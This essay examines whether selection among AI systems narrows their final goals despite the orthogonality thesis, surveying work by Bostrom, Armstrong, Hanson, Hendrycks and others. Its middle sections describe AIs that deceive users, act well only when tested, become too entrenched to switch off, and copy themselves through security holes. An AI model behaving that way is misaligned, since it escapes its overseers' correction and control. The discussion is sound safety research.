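# Does Competition Narrow AI Goals Despite the Orthogonality Thesis?

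## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal, the way most people want money. If the thesis is true, an AI system could surpass every human at science, planning and persuasion while caring only about the number of paperclips in the universe, the stock example in the literature.

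Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually argue against people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. A different objection grants that a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its final goal, but starts from competition. Selection is the process by which variants that spread faster become a larger share of a population. If AI systems with some final goals gain computing power, money or copies faster than the rest, selection could leave only a few kinds of goals in existence. The economist Robin Hanson and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, have both argued along these lines. *The selfish machine* summarizes Hendrycks's view as holding that AI systems already undergo natural selection in the race among companies and militaries. Whether this contradicts the orthogonality thesis depends on how exactly the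 thesis is worded.

### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever, and he thinks an AI with a goal like that would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

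The narrow definition of intelligence lets the thesis avoid most disputes about morality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the thesis requires only that the man could still be an excellent planner. There may also be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an AI could lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be able to build spaceships.

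The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complex goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but not easy to produce in practice.

Bostrom thinks it is still possible to predict how advanced AI will behave. Predictions can draw on what the designers intended or, if the AI is a copy of a human mind, on the human motives it has probably inherited. They can also draw on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources, better technology and protection of their final goals against change. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a 2025 paper, describes this convergence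 as a "default tendency" among agents with most possible final goals.

Instrumental convergence can occur without any narrowing of final goals. The sand counter and the paperclip maker would both gather resources, but for different purposes. Instrumental convergence also does not depend on selection. *The Selfish Machine* treats instrumental convergence and selection as separate routes to power-seeking AI, since an AI with no evolutionary history would still have reason to stay in existence and acquire resources.

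Bostrom relies on selection at one point, in a remark about aliens. An intelligent alien would be the product of evolution, so one could reasonably expect it to care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. This contrast holds for an AI that comes directly from a designer, but it is less secure for AI systems that have competed with one another for a thousand generations, a case Bostrom does not discuss there.

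### Armstrong's narrower claim

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a restricted version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), after conceding that the original, "taken literally, is false". He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that the agent needs twenty years to work out each time it checks. His restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals."

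Armstrong treats the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals "can exist". He does not try to show that the two vary freely "in any dynamical sense", which he says could be hard even to define. A dynamical claim would have to cover what happens over time, as agents improve themselves, build successors and crowd one another out. The thesis is like a complete and correct list of legal chess positions, which gives little idea of which positions strong players reach.

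One argument that a highly intelligent agent could exist with any goal starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine giving such an ideal agent any goal G and asking it to design a machine that would pursue G in the real world. Anyone who denies that the machine can exist must hold that even this designer would fail. Armstrong points out that they must also hold, among other things, that no evolutionary or environmental pressures could ever produce a highly efficient intelligence with goal G. But a breeder who rewarded paperclip production for long enough might well end up with a brilliant paperclip maker. The selection objection is consistent with this, since it is only that the competition AI systems will actually face is unlike such breeding.

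Armstrong is more cautious about the AI systems that humans could build. He says his arguments do not "prove" the thesis for them, and he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. He argues partly from the range of human motives, which runs from those of saints to those of serial killers. Programmers who can build human-level AI could probably build one with a goal similar to any that a person has had. For superintelligence, he imagines an oracle, a system that only answers questions accurately. If a human-level AI with goal G were connected to the oracle and could ask it which action would best serve G, the two together would be a superintelligence with goal G.

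Two of Armstrong's footnotes come close to discussing selection, though he develops neither remark. In one, he points out that famous people are those whose societies allowed them to rise, so their motives are already a reduced sample of human motives. In the other, he notes that if someone built an AI with a niche goal and copied it millions of times, the goal would no longer be niche.

His advice to AI designers is correspondingly modest. A specific team using specific methods will build the first advanced AIs, probably aiming for a narrow range of possible goals. For that team, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that they must work carefully to instill the goals they value.

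### The five steps that Convergence requires

Armstrong names two ways in which the thesis could fail for superintelligent AI. Incompleteness is the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence that humans design. Convergence is the stronger claim that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals", where small means smaller than the present range of human motives. He argues that Convergence requires all of the following, for the vast majority of goals G:

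1. A superintelligence with goal G is possible.
2. Some entity has goal G and is able to build a superintelligent AI.
3. Whenever that entity tries to give the AI goal G, it fails, and the AI converges on some other goal.
4. It fails even if it knows about the convergence and does what it can to prevent it.
5. If the entity instead raises its own intelligence in stages, it cannot hold on to G along the way.

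Armstrong thinks he has established the first two. The other three are hard to believe alongside them. A builder who wants G has a strong reason to want a successor that shares G, because one with another goal will do less for G. A builder with immoral goals would program the AI to ignore morality and "use every trick" to stop its goals from drifting. *General purpose intelligence*, the draft Armstrong posted for comment in 2012, lacks the fifth step. One commenter on the draft suggested that efficient agents with strange goals might be possible but unstable, so that any small drift would carry them toward other goals.

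This is a good argument against the idea that hard thinking leads every mind to the same values. It does not address selection, which can narrow the mix of goals even when every builder succeeds. Suppose that a hundred companies each build one AI, each with a different final goal, and that every AI makes perfect copies of itself, including its goal. Ninety-nine of the lineages grow at the same rate, and the other multiplies by a factor 10 percent larger in each round of copying. That lineage begins with 1 percent of the population and has about 54 percent after fifty rounds and more than 99 percent after a hundred. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are all false in this example. Even if one of the other companies had foreseen the outcome and protected its AI's goal perfectly, that AI's share would still have shrunk.

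In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin distinguish transformational theories, in which the individual members of a population change, from variational ones, in which the population changes because some types persist and others disappear, "without any successive changes in the individual members". A transformational theory of AI goals requires Armstrong's five steps, but the selection objection is variational.

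Strictly read, it also has a weaker conclusion than Convergence, because it is only about what share of a population holds each goal. The ninety-nine other goals existed, a few agents may still hold them, and nothing prevents someone from building another agent that does. The difference may not matter much to people living in a world where 99 percent of AI systems pursue the same goal.

Armstrong asks believers in Convergence "why not divergence?" If builders cannot give AIs the goals they intend, accidents and faulty programming should make AI goals more varied. Selection offers an answer, because unequal growth could then remove most of that variety. But this answer assumes, as the example above did, that the fast lineage grew faster because of its final goal. If it grew faster only because it had better hardware, a second run of the same history could end with a different goal becoming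 dominant. Goals would narrow each time, but with no tendency toward a particular set.

Commenters on the 2012 draft saw part of this. One proposed a "partial convergence" thesis, that goals produced by cultural or organic evolution tend to have features in common, and complained that Armstrong had picked counter-theses that were too strong in order to criticize them. The published paper still has only two counter-theses, Incompleteness and Convergence. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) goes further. He expects that in a struggle among powerful AIs, the winners would be systems that do not try to preserve their goals and simply create the most powerful successors they can. Goals would then change from one generation to the next, again without anyone having tried and failed to keep them.

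### Possible, buildable and likely

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one. A pairing of high intelligence with some goal is possible if logic and physics allow it. It is buildable if people, or AIs that people have made, could produce it. It is likely if existing methods, motives and pressures would tend to bring it about and let it last. For example, piloted aircraft that flap their wings are possible and buildable, since engineers have flown them, but no airline operates one.

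Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes three claims. The core thesis is that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal, and it does not extend to every way of constructing agents. The second claim is that some humanly feasible method leaves builders free to choose the goal. The third, "pragmatic inevitability", is that almost all feasible methods produce an agent that behaves as if it were pursuing one particular goal. The selection objection is close to this third claim, except that goals narrow because of competition after agents are built, rather than because of the methods used to build them. The entry has a heading for objections from "selection filters", but the only text under it is a note to write the passage.

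Goertzel argues that an outcome can be possible without being likely. He writes that thermodynamics in principle allows your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about this. The AIs that people create will not be random draws from the space of possible minds, because humans will design and teach them and the physical world will shape them afterward. This is a sound reply to anyone who argues that AI will probably be hostile because most possible minds would be. But it doesn't by itself show that AI will be safe, since a process that is far from random can still produce something terrible.

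Critics say Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" slides from a claim about what is possible to one about what is likely. Armstrong appears to mean that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible. Readers can easily take him to mean that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, which is a statistical claim, and his arguments supply no statistics. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the wording, and it applied even more to the 2012 draft, which included a "Bayesian" version of the thesis based on how little anyone yet knew about how AI would develop. A commenter replied that a Bayesian would think in probabilities rather than possibilities. Armstrong said he would restructure the section, and it does not appear in the published paper.

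The charge mostly fails as a complaint about the argument. Armstrong disclaims any dynamical reading and tells designers that the thesis is a warning. Even in the draft, he expected the thesis to "have pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, meaning that any goal would still be possible in theory but particular goals would by then be the likely ones. The critics are right, however, that the five steps refute only a claim about all superintelligences. The selection objection is only that there is a strong tendency toward a few goals, and such a tendency, with exceptions, could be real even if steps 3, 4 and 5 are false.

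The title of the online essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* is too strong, because selection cannot make a possible agent impossible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, makes a better distinction. It accepts "logical orthogonality", the existence of a brilliant paperclip maker somewhere among possible minds, and rejects "empirical orthogonality", the view that arbitrary goals would remain a plausible end point after realistic training, self-modification and competition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that intelligence and values were never separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This objection is about evolved minds. It may bear on which AIs are likely, but it would count against the thesis itself only if evolution were the only way to make an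 intelligent agent.

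## How selection could narrow the goals of AI systems

Selection requires that the members of a population differ from one another, that later members resemble the earlier ones they come from, and that some kinds multiply faster than others. Lewontin stated these conditions for living things, but without reference to genes or bodies. For selection to narrow the final goals of AI systems, the systems must differ in their goals, pass those goals on to copies or successors, and multiply at rates that depend on which goal they have.

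The difference in growth can be much smaller than in the earlier example of the hundred companies. Suppose two groups of AI systems start out equally large, one that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to breed roses. In each period the theorem provers grow by 10 percent and the rose breeders by 9 percent. After n periods there are (1.10/1.09)^n theorem provers for every rose breeder. This ratio is about 2.5 after 100 periods and about 96 after 500, when the theorem provers make up 99 percent of all the systems. No system has changed its goal, and the rose breeders have multiplied more than a billion billion times over. No real population could grow that much, but the shares would be the same if a shortage of computers slowed both groups in proportion.

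An equation named after the geneticist George Price separates the two ways in which the average of a population can change. If z is some trait and w is the number of copies that a system leaves in the next period (counting itself, if it survives), then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance term is selection: it is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers differences between a system and its copies, such as copying errors or deliberate redesign. Let z be 1 for a theorem prover and 0 for a rose breeder, so that the average is the theorem provers' share. Every copy keeps its goal, so the copying term is zero. The selection term comes to 0.25 × 0.01/1.095, which takes the share from 50 percent to about 50.2 percent in the first period. If both groups grew by 10 percent, the selection term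 would be zero as well, and nothing would narrow however long one waited.

### Hanson's prediction

*On Evolved Values* (Hanson 2021) makes the starkest prediction of narrowing. Evolution favors creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run. Hanson argues that if we describe such a creature as having beliefs and values, the two together must make it behave roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where its ancestors evolved. Humans mostly lack an explicit wish for many descendants, but they have a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand and that used to have the same effect.

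Hanson expects further selection to replace our jumble of inherited habits with an explicit desire for more descendants. Those habits suit the conditions that produced them, but an agent with an explicit goal can work out what to do in conditions its ancestors never met. Given enough selection, our descendants would "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants." Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows and applies it to both biological and artificial descendants.

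Rules and governments do not change the prediction much. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favor descendants who please them. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favor those who gain influence over it. If an autocrat decides, selection will favor those who please the autocrat. In each case, pleasing the authorities is an instrumental goal. Hanson thinks the same holds if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units.

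He also answers people who think they can win the evolutionary game by spreading a habit they like. Even if you persuade many people to wear purple, the habit will eventually decline if whatever made you promote it reproduces less than its rivals, because there will be fewer and fewer promoters. You can decide not to care about winning, but then tendencies like yours will become a shrinking share of future behavior.

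Hanson added a qualification to the essay soon afterward. Selection may have many possible equilibria, or stable states it could settle into, and in some of them maximizing reproduction might also maximize other things that people value. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long, and the equilibrium might itself drift toward other values. Still, the qualification weakens the prediction, because selection acts directly on behavior rather than goals. Two agents that behave alike will spread alike, even if one wants descendants for their own sake and the other wants them as a means to something else. This possibility is known as strategy-stealing.

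### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks argues that AI already comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so there will be many different systems. Inheritance does not require exact copying, because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments even when they train a new system from scratch. Customers and rivals also adopt or imitate some systems more than others. The speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks thinks software could pass through millions of them in a human lifetime. As AI systems take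 over the work of designing their successors, he expects the intentions of the original human designers to matter less and less.

"Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has selfish intentions. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. By the same standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the term even to an AI that helps people build smarter but less interpretable systems, since this reduces human control. Such a wide definition makes it easier to show that selection favors selfish AI, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because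 it would include an ordinary spreadsheet program that replaced a room of bookkeepers.

The more worrying mechanisms involve deception and control. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, particularly when its users cannot check its answers. A system so entangled in a company's operations that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to last than one that is easy to switch off. Systems that gain money and influence can do more for their owners, who then have a reason to use them more widely. Hendrycks also imagines a company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" while a more scrupulous rival tells its AI "don't break the law". The first AI has more options and will sometimes do better.

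As evidence that competition already works against safety, he compares Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the neural networks that replaced programs like it. Engineers could read Deep Blue's rules, but nobody can read a neural network in the same way. The comparison shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

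Most of the paper is about behavior, and selfish behavior is compatible with many final goals. A rose breeder that deceives its owners and hoards computers can still have roses as its final goal. Hendrycks does predict that final goals will narrow, in a passage on what he calls "fitness convergence". AI systems that can edit their own code could also edit their own values. Some might come to value their own propagation above everything else, and these would outcompete the others until all competitive AI systems had propagation as their main goal. Armstrong's case against Convergence suggests that most agents would resist such an edit, but goals could still narrow if a few agents changed anyway, by accident or by somebody's design, and then grew faster than the rest.

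Hendrycks next asks whether the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would also protect humans from AI. They might instead lead AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Reciprocity works while each side can return the other's help, but a much more capable AI might gain as little from dealing with us as we do from dealing with ravens. Kin selection favors helping those who share one's inherited information, and AI systems would share far more of it with one another than with humans, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Group selection can make members of a group kind to each other and vicious toward outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

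He also doubts that morality would protect humans. It would do so only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, AI systems act on them, and the results are good for humans. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total happiness, might replace humans with happier machines because humans use too much space and energy.

Hendrycks's remedies include training objectives that reward good behavior, an artificial conscience, tools for inspecting an AI's plans, human regulators, and coalitions of AI systems that restrain selfish ones. One proposal is a "moral parliament", which the AI simulates to decide how to act. If people think there is a 40 percent chance that utilitarianism is correct, utilitarians hold 40 percent of the seats, other moral theories hold the rest, and the AI acts on whatever the delegates agree. Hendrycks expects every safeguard to have holes, so he recommends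 using several together. For example, an AI could behave well only when it detects a test, just as Volkswagen's engineers built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

### Who does the selecting

Humans have something to offer AI systems now, because they decide which systems to copy. The argument that humans would have nothing to offer AI leaves this out. The objection that the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise in *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, centers on this control. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at unequal rates, so their evolution meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Yet most dogs are meek and friendly, because breeders wanted them to be and killed or refused to breed the ones that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich count selection as domestication if humans control reproduction.

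Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of moving between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, which domestication also meets, and then predicts the traits that blind selection tends to produce. This is a good objection to the step from "AI systems undergo selection" to "AI systems will become selfish". Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI systems would be safe, since an army could breed them for killing as people have bred dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

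Market competition could still lead humans to select badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI has many more uses and many more ways to fail than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to know what to test for.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks offered only verbal arguments where biologists and economists would build a formal model. He wanted a model in which people, at least for a while, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. In this model, people could also give AI systems contracts with incentives, as employers do with workers, and stop investing in those that shirk.

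In a crude model, humans can reverse a small growth advantage by deleting a small share of the selfish systems in each period. Suppose the theorem provers in the earlier example owe their extra growth to selfish behavior, and developers delete 1 percent of them in each period. Their growth factor falls from 1.10 to 1.089, just below the rose breeders' 1.09. If developers delete 2 percent, there are about 250 rose breeders for every theorem prover after 500 periods. But if some of the selfish systems are better at hiding, developers will mostly delete the others. Once developers delete fewer than about 0.9 percent of the hidden systems in each period, those systems will again outgrow the rose breeders.

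Boudry and Friederich call the appeal to hidden selfishness close to circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already in order to hide it. That seems too strong, since selection always starts from existing variants, and a few slightly selfish systems would be enough to start it. Their stronger argument is that the trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

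The dispute continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI is moving toward the ecosystem scenario. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have published its parameters, and those who do may want it to hold attention or evade filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and he argues that having many different selectors makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over. His argument counts against narrowing as well as selfishness, but only up to a point, because nearly all dogs tolerate people even though they differ greatly in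 shape and work.

Müller and colleagues also object that breeding animals for milk or fur did not affect farmers' ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example offers little reassurance about systems that act in the world and write software. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security holes to make unauthorized copies. As they acknowledge, evolution did not produce these abilities, but the abilities could allow an ecosystem to start.

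By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research, so Hendrycks was right that AI would help to design its successors. Humans still decided what to release. In September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October and would have handled more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

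This is an example of domestication, and it goes against a commercial incentive. But it is a single decision by one company about faults that its tests happened to reveal. A release decision comes at the end of a long process, and the more of that process AI systems carry out, the more variants they will have kept or discarded before a person sees the result. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. Without such thresholds, nobody can tell how far control has already moved from breeders to an ecosystem.

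### Whether selection would last

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would follow even if humans lost control. They argue that superintelligent systems could plan their own development, so they would have little reason to submit to clumsy trial and error. One answer is that foresight alone does not give a system control over rivals that grow faster. The systems would have to stop competing or agree on limits to gain that control.

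In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, which supported larger populations that tended to win fights over territory. Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent such a future.

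- **World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage. This would be a singleton, a single decision-maker with enough power to prevent any serious competition.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent powers could agree to forgo such practices. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves.
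- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defense is much easier than attack, a community can ignore competitive pressure without fear of conquest.

Each has its difficulties. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though very uneven economic growth might allow one to. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent, and Assadi notes that a similar jump could take a country from 15 percent to 95. A world government would also have to last, since even a million years is a small part of the time that life on Earth has left. Rival powers find it hard to prove their strength without giving away secrets, and hard to bind themselves to promises, though better verification technology might help with both. A defensive advantage protects what a group already holds but doesn't stop others from claiming the rest. If the rose breeders have an impregnable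 planet and the theorem provers settle the rest of the galaxy, the rose breeders are safe, but their share of the total still falls toward zero.

If competition would certainly prevail once all three conditions failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Assadi gives no estimate. Someone who thinks that each condition has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, should put the risk at one in eight or more. To bring that minimum below 1 percent, they would need to be nearly 80 percent confident that each condition will hold.

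In modern history, countries and companies have kept many inefficient practices for generations, which may seem to count against this argument. Assadi suggests that this is partly because technology changes so quickly. A practice that works well at one level of technology has little time to spread before conditions change, so selection may become stronger if progress slows. The growth example also depends on stable conditions, since one goal had to keep its small advantage for 500 periods in a row.

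AI might also make it possible to keep values fixed. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that an AI need not age, that digital error correction could preserve complicated values indefinitely, and that its owners could reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. Preserving values exactly would set the copying term in Price's equation to zero but leave the selection term unchanged. No new variants would arise, but existing ones could still grow at different rates, as the theorem provers and rose breeders did. To stop the narrowing as well, someone would need to enforce equal growth or prevent competition. A singleton whose AI systems preserved its goals exactly could stop both drift and narrowing, but the world would then be left with the singleton's goals.

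Hanson agrees that stopping evolution, or nearly stopping it, is the only way to avoid this outcome, and that it would take a strong government over all of civilization. He rejects the idea because he thinks it would work only until that civilization met expanding aliens who had not stopped evolving. He also thinks stasis in a changing universe risks "rot", in which a civilization clings to its old values while its influence declines, but he does not explain how this would happen. The worry is reasonable if the government freezes technology and institutions along with values, but less convincing if it fixes only final goals, since a civilization could keep the same goals while changing all its methods of pursuing them.

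## Whether final goals affect success in competition

Competition selects on behavior, so it can narrow final goals only if AIs with different final goals behave differently. If the instrumental convergence that Bostrom describes goes far enough, a capable AI whose final goal is to prove theorems and one whose final goal is to breed roses might build the same factories, write the same software and copy themselves at the same rate. Competition would then leave the mix of final goals unchanged. Instrumental convergence is therefore the main obstacle to the idea that AI goals will narrow, though it can look like support for it. Anyone who predicts narrowing has to name something that a final goal makes an AI do, or refuse to do, that puts it at a disadvantage against rivals.

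### Copying the winner

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, such as tic-tac-toe, an extra move never hurts a player's position. If the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) assumes that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is power that its holder can later use for any purpose. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he worries about ways it could fail. For example, people might hand their resources to an AI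 that does not share their goals because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

Copying does not remove differences in patience. Suppose the rose breeders and the theorem provers start out equally rich, but the breeders immediately spend half their wealth on roses and invest the rest on the same terms as the provers. Their share of the total falls from one half to one third and stays there. Christiano accepts that agents who care more about the long term may get a one-time advantage of this kind. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that even a single loss could deprive humanity of much of what the universe has to offer, and was not sure that it would happen only once. If the breeders instead spend 1 percent of their wealth on roses in every period, their share keeps falling. Competition therefore selects against goals that concern the present, but it does not favor one goal about the far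 future over another.

Dai also doubted that humans could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they would not need to understand it, because they could tell their own AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and let it choose the methods.

### Colonizing space

Space colonization is a useful test case, because a race for unclaimed stars could last billions of years and give even small differences time to matter. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled such a race. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds, most of which die on the way. At the frontier, where every oasis is still empty, the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

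G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered by launch, after paying for the launch facility, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip.

Suppose that each frontier colony can expect to found two others. Its colonists could instead leave earlier with half the resources, found only one colony, and get ahead of their neighbors. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until G has fallen to 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds each colony launches survives. The leading colonists then travel at the highest average speed they can sustain without dying out. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems. He also assumes that the race has gone on long enough for the fastest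 to lead.

The result concerns speed, and it is compatible with any final goal that makes its holder travel at full speed. Hanson's colonists behind the frontier do care only about descendants, but he assumes this. In his equation, the value of landing a seed somewhere is the number of its offspring that will land successfully, multiplied by the value of the places where they land. The equation gives no value to anything else a colony might do with a star. Hanson infers that stragglers would hurry after the frontier and leave many resources unused behind them.

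In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighboring civilizations that set out at about the same time to colonize an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed and delay building until they reached the most distant galaxies available.

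The plan slows the Eudaimonians slightly, since each probe must carry instructions about what to do at the end. But a self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge technical library, and Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that data. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the slowdown might be one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would make far more difference.

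This penalty doesn't matter in practice because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding too quickly for any probe to catch them, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years, too short a distance for the Eudaimonians to fall significantly behind. In an endless universe without this limit, even so small a penalty would be ruinous. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken nearly everything beyond.

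Shulman also considered whether the Eudaimonians' probes might mutate into locusts on the way. Like Assadi, he thought digital error correction could keep a goal intact. He expected redundant copies and error-correcting codes to make serious mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth.

Hanson agreed in a comment that the plan would work for colonists who held a large part of the first wave, but warned that it takes "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter objected that the Eudaimonians might have to use everything they had claimed to defend it. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help them. A threatened civilization might have to give up very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool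 so that computing takes less energy, but it could still use its stars quickly.

The figure of one part in a trillion is a guess about machines that nobody has designed. But the argument would still hold if the penalty were much larger, as long as the resulting gap stayed small compared with the distances between the places worth reaching.

### Where copying fails

In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can copy everything their rivals do. His main example is a locust-like agent, which values growth and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would make the trip to the next one 1 percent faster. A paperclip maker would refuse because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, but a locust would have no other use for the galaxy. Over 10 billion light-years, a 1 percent difference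 in speed comes to 100 million light-years, ten billion times the gap in Shulman's example.

Shulman's Eudaimonians would also burn some resources for speed. Early in the race, they would do so whenever the extra speed gained them more than they burned, and they would stop as the universe filled up and there was less left to win. They would fall behind only where the Locusts burned more than the speed was worth. How much ground they would lose depends on the physics of space travel, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on that.

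Carlsmith lists several other differences between agents that could make strategy-stealing fail. They would have different effects on the mix of goals.

| Difference | How it matters in competition | What would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Locust-like values | Locusts burn what others want to keep | Growth as a final goal |
| Moral constraints | Scrupulous agents will not lie, cheat or steal | Any goal without scruples attached |
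| Harm from the winning strategy | The best strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which some agents count as a loss | Any goal indifferent to that harm |
| Vulnerable dependants | Agents that care about frail humans must protect them | Goals with nobody to protect |
| Value drift | Keeping successors loyal to a goal uses up resources | Indifference to what successors want |
| Persuasiveness | Some values win converts more easily | Whatever persuades |
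| Reflection | Agents that stop to examine their plans act later | Haste, in pursuit of any goal |

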